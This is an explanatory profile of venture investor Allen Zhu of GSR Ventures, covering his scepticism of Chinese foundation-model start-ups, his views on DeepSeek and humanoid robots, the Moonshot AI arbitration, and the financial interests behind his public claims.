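After ofo, Zhu promised to avoid companies that burn money. Business software fitted that promise because customers pay for it from the start. KrASIA's *GSR Allen Zhu* (undated, probably late 2018) reports that he expected the sector to boom. Young Chinese people were less willing to take full-time jobs, so employers needed help with recruiting and managing them. Software was also moving from expensive licences to online subscriptions, and AI was making it more useful.

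GSR already owned part of such a company, Recurrent AI, which sells AI software for marketing and customer service. Zhang Yutong had invested in it in 2016, so Zhu's firm was backing AI well before ChatGPT, as a way to improve products that businesses would pay for.

### The quarrel over ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Zhu said the chatbot might be a curse for AI start-ups because it could outdo many of their products, Jiang reports in *Amid China’s AI investment fever, a debate*. Chinese media made this sound harsher. 字母榜 quotes one headline in which he tells founders to give up any fantasy of raising money for the next two or three years.

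Three months later, Fu Sheng, chief executive of the internet company Cheetah Mobile, shared a report of the remark and called Zhu "fearlessly ignorant." Fu wrote that half of Silicon Valley's start-ups were already working with ChatGPT. The two men then argued on WeChat. Zhu told founders not to have blind faith in general-purpose models, and described himself as China's most active early investor in specialised products that use AI to generate content.

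Zhu and Fu were partly arguing about different things. Zhu was happy to fund start-ups that used someone else's model, but he objected to start-ups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products can run. Fu thought he was underestimating that opportunity. China already had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters by May 2023, according to Jiang, so most of their makers were likely to fail. But one success could have paid for many failures, and several of the strongest Chinese model companies, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, started that year.

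### His case against model companies

Zhu set out his argument in a 2024 interview with the technology journalist Zhang Xiaojun, and has repeated and extended it since. He says new model companies have no users and no exclusive data, while large companies such as Tencent have both and can add a model to products people already use.

Building a foundation model is also expensive, so investors cannot test one with a small sum, and they have to pay a high price for the shares before anyone knows whether the company can earn money. 字母榜 reports that Zhu still wanted to spend one or two million yuan to find out whether an AI product had paying users, much as he had tested Ele.me with a small first cheque.

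He also expects customers to leave easily. Most businesses use a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Zhu told Rao in 2026 that a rival offering an equally good model at 5% or 10% of the price could take every customer overnight. He expects profit margins to fall to those of a water or electricity company, 10% to 20% before overheads.

Finally, he couldn't see how an investor would sell the shares, so he avoided discussing an investment with Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the model company Baichuan. In 2024 he predicted that no independent model companies would remain in five years, and said the best outcome for China's six leading model start-ups was a sale to a large technology company.

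Zhu therefore preferred AI applications, which serve a particular use and could earn money immediately. He had not invested in any Chinese company focused on large language models in 2023, according to SCMP's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*, and he attributed other investors' enthusiasm to a fear of missing out.

Zhu admits that applications have some of the same weaknesses. At a Beijing forum in March 2025 he called them "shell wrappers" and said they had no built-in protection against competitors, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025). Companies had to find protection elsewhere, for example in special hardware, their own data or a close fit with how customers work. Hong Jing, founder of the investment firm Gaocheng Capital, pointed out that Chinese companies make up only 4% of the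 world's business-software companies valued at more than $10 billion, so even a good Chinese application may struggle to become a very large business.

Zhu judges AI applications by whether users stay. *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors* (Liu, 2025) reports that he said in September 2025 that people try a new AI product, pay for the first month, and then stop. In his Peking University talk a year later, he gave rough retention targets, which 企业家杂志 reports as more than 50% of users the next month and more than 20% after six months. An investor can check those numbers within half a year for a small sum, which is probably the strongest practical reason for a firm of GSR's size to prefer applications.

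### DeepSeek changes his mind, up to a price

DeepSeek made Zhu much more optimistic about AI. In early 2025, after it released a model that rivalled the best American ones, he said DeepSeek was close to making him believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. DoNews went further in a headline of 18 March 2025, reporting that he did believe in it.

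Zhu also said he would certainly invest if DeepSeek raised money, whatever the price. 字母榜 dates this offer to March, but the podcast in which he made it is dated 7 February. He was unlikely to have to act on the offer at the time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused to meet investors and regarded venture money as a burden, according to 证券时报 (Securities Times), and DeepSeek's parent company, a quantitative investment firm, paid its bills.

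His advice to founders stayed the same. At the March 2025 forum he told them to use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and run, and not to waste money training their own. A good free model made it harder for other companies to sell theirs, so DeepSeek's success fitted his argument.

Zhu didn't take part when DeepSeek raised money in 2026. According to the first reports in April, the company was seeking $300 million at a valuation above $10 billion, but the valuation rose about fivefold in less than a month. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Zhu said the price was out of GSR's range and that investing would be pointless.

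Zhu hadn't meant "whatever the price" literally, and he had a sensible reason to refuse in 2026. If GSR had spent the whole of its planned $350 million China fund on DeepSeek, it would have owned less than 0.6% of the company, and DeepSeek would have had to be worth over $600 billion for the fund to make ten times its money. The venture firm IDG Capital did invest, but it put in 3 billion yuan, which was more than GSR's whole planned fund.

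DeepSeek also shows a weakness in his idea that latecomers have the advantage. Companies developing products may benefit from being late, but an investor who waits until the technology works has to pay more for a stake because there is less uncertainty.

### The returns he missed

Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the model companies Zhu had dismissed, listed in Hong Kong in early 2026. The table gives values from September and October 2026 for the listed companies and Moonshot, and from June for DeepSeek. Dollar conversions are approximate.

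| Company | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | $62 billion | Funding round, including the new money |
| Moonshot AI | $50 billion | Reported private funding round |
| Zhipu | $46 billion (HK$360 billion) | Share price |
| MiniMax | $13 billion (HK$100 billion) | Share price |

Meituan's return on the shares it bought in Zhipu's B2 round was 428% at the closing price on 4 September 2026, according to a calculation that 字母榜 cites. If that figure means profit, each $1 million had become about $5.3 million on paper. This is a very good result, but in a fund that put equal amounts into 20 companies, one such investment would recover only about a quarter of the total money invested. Investors who bought Zhipu shares earlier at lower prices probably did better.

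The listings disprove Zhu's argument about exits. He had expected model companies to need a buyer, but investors can sell Zhipu and MiniMax shares on the stock market once any restrictions on early shareholders end. His doubts about profits have held up better. 字母榜 found public reports of a profit for only one model company worldwide, Anthropic, the American maker of Claude.

His five-year forecast runs until 2029. It looks much weaker than it did in 2024, because several independent companies now have billions of dollars or a stock-market listing. It could still prove right, but many companies would have to fail or be taken over for none to remain independent.

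In September 2026 Zhu predicted that this might be the last year for foundation models as a stock market story, and that investors would need a new one in 2027. He thinks shares in Anthropic and the Chinese model companies will lose their novelty once the companies have listed. The prediction is hard to test because there is no agreed point at which a story ends, and the companies could keep growing after investors lose interest.

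In the same interview, he forecast that demand for AI hardware would at least triple in 2027 and that applications would take off. He sees no bubble in the AI industry as a whole, although he thinks some companies with trillion-level valuations are certainly overpriced. He believes revenue that stops growing will be the sign of a bursting bubble.

None of these accounts gives GSR's returns on its AI applications, so they can't show how much of the missed profit Zhu made up elsewhere.

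### Leaving robotics

Zhu invested early in humanoid robots but soon changed his mind. According to Shen's *Chinese venture capital veteran Allen Zhu questions humanoid robots' commercial value*, Zhu revealed in March 2025 that GSR had been selling its stakes in the sector over the previous few months, which set off a heated debate in China. TMTPost names Flexiv, Songyan Dynamics and Galaxea (星海图) among the companies.

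Zhu had asked several robot makers who their customers would be, and thought the customers they described were imaginary. He doubted that anyone would spend more than 100,000 yuan on a robot for the jobs they described. Universities and competitors bought the machines for research, and state-owned companies used them as display pieces. Zhu also took the general agreement that robots would succeed as a signal to sell.

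Investors kept buying, and in the first half of 2026, Chinese companies working on AI for robots and other machines raised more than 90 billion yuan. Twenty-two of them had valuations above 10 billion yuan, and Galaxea was reportedly preparing to list. Zhu told 饶 that he had left "a bit early" and that the bubble was bigger than he had expected. He still didn't want to buy back in, and said a 400 billion yuan valuation for the robot maker Unitree was far too high.

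GSR's known stakes were small. It paid 600,000 yuan for 0.3% of Galaxea, which implies a valuation of 200 million yuan, and 3.2 million yuan for about 1.62% of Songyan, which implies nearly the same valuation. If Galaxea is now worth 10 billion yuan and GSR had kept its full 0.3%, the stake would be worth 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million), or 50 times its cost. Selling early was a mistake on price, but holding the stakes would have barely changed the result of a $350 million fund unless GSR had bought much more.

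Zhu hasn't rejected robots altogether. GSR has backed the warehouse-robot company Nimble Robotics and Shihang, which makes underwater robots. Their robots do specific jobs, so it is easier to find out who will pay for them.

### The dispute over Moonshot

Moonshot differs from the other model companies because GSR indirectly owned a small part of it through Recurrent AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and its chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao, had earlier co-founded Recurrent, which received Moonshot shares when they started Moonshot in 2023. GSR chose not to invest in Moonshot directly.

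In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors, including GSR, started arbitration in Hong Kong. They alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had set up Moonshot and raised money before getting the investors' consent. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) also names Sequoia China as a claimant, but TechNode's list of the five does not include it.

Zhu said Moonshot had started as a project inside Recurrent, which developed it for more than two years. Recurrent's board did not sign the resolution approving the split until January 2024. Zhu argued that even this approval might be invalid because Zhang Yutong, his former colleague at GSR, had a conflict of interest. According to Zhu, she had concealed 9 million Moonshot shares, 14% of the company, while Recurrent's investors received 9.5% through Recurrent. He said GSR had dismissed her for breaching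 her duties to its LPs and to Recurrent's shareholders. Earlier reports had said she left to pursue her own career plans.

Yang said instead that he had agreed on the split with Recurrent's chief executive in February 2023, given up half his own Recurrent shares without payment and helped Recurrent sell some of its Moonshot shares when it needed cash. He also said that Recurrent's board had approved the arrangement and that Zhang Yutong's shares were payment for her long-term work as a co-founder. A person close to Moonshot told 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) that she would need four years to earn them in full. The founders' lawyers said the claims had no basis in law or fact.

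Both men could be right about the dates, since Yang may have had the chief executive's agreement in 2023 and the board's signature only in 2024. Neither side's public account establishes whether the investors knew about Zhang Yutong's shares when the board approved the split. If she hid them, the investors approved a deal without knowing that one of its decision-makers stood to gain from it. She had made no public statement by the time of TechNode's December 2024 report.

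The person close to Moonshot also objected that the investors had not believed in the company and now wanted its shares. That describes Zhu fairly well, but it doesn't answer his complaint. If Recurrent was entitled to more of Moonshot, Recurrent's shareholders were too, whatever they thought of foundation models.

In December 2024 Zhu offered to drop his claims against Yang and the founding team. He told 北京商报 that he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and didn't care about the shares. But the case continued, and by late February 2025 both sides had paid the arbitration centre's fees and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

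Moonshot's success has made the dispute more expensive. In October 2026, its executives were in talks to settle with Recurrent before a planned Hong Kong listing, according to the Reuters story *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (AsiaOne, 2026). Recurrent and some of its investors had accused Yang and Zhang Yutao of misleading Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at its expense. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The lawyers' letter containing them did not name the investors, according to 金融界's *消息称月之暗面CEO杨植麟等高管正谈判 拟在IPO前和解股东纠纷* (2026), so GSR's part in the latest talks is uncertain.

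Recurrent's side wanted compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, possibly worth more than $700 million at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026). That sum is about 2.3% of the company's value, so the original shares must now make up only about a fifth of the total. At Moonshot's later valuation of about $50 billion, the same stake would be worth nearly $1.2 billion. The mid-October reports describe talks but no ruling or settlement.

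### Plain speaking and its limits

Zhu's arguments with Fu and the robot companies gave him a reputation for saying what other investors keep to themselves. Zhang Ying, a founding partner of the venture firm Matrix Partners China, thought this outspokenness would lose Zhu business. After Zhu's robot remarks, Zhang wondered which good robotics company would still want to talk to Zhu, let alone take his money.

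A 投中网 essay by a self-described fan with no business or personal ties to Zhu praises him for judging companies by whether they make money and not hiding behind talk of national strategy. The writer once asked Zhu whether he would invest in large models if he were a young investor without a track record. Zhu replied by asking why such a person couldn't wait. That answer is easier for Zhu to give because he already has a stake in Xiaohongshu.

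The essay also mentions a suspicion that Zhu rejected large models because of his quarrel with Zhang Yutong. That is unlikely to have been his original reason, because he was arguing against foundation models by June 2023, well over a year before he publicly accused her.

His financial interests are a better reason to be cautious about his claims. GSR funds AI applications, which become more profitable when models get cheaper, as Zhu regularly predicts they will. When he praised Recurrent at the March 2025 forum as an example of business AI that makes money, GSR owned part of the company and was pursuing the arbitration. He may believe what he says, but founders and investors should know about these interests when they weigh his claims.

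Tencent News published his 2026 interview with 饶, and at least six of the questions mention WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work. Zhu called WorkBuddy the clear leader and said GSR used it to analyse the accounts of companies it had backed. He also said large companies would dominate AI office assistants, leaving start-ups to build specialised tools for their platforms. Six months earlier, he had suggested that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could become the next main gateway for users, and encouraged start-ups to build on it. His reasons for preferring WorkBuddy are plausible, since it works with the messages and documents companies already keep in Tencent's software, but a Tencent publication is unlikely to publish criticism of it.

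Zhu says almost nothing in that interview about preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. When he talks about safety, he means product security, such as letting staff query GSR's databases through an AI assistant without opening the databases directly. The summary of his Peking University talk doesn't mention such harm either. Even when DeepSeek nearly convinced him that AGI was possible, he responded publicly by saying he wanted to buy shares.
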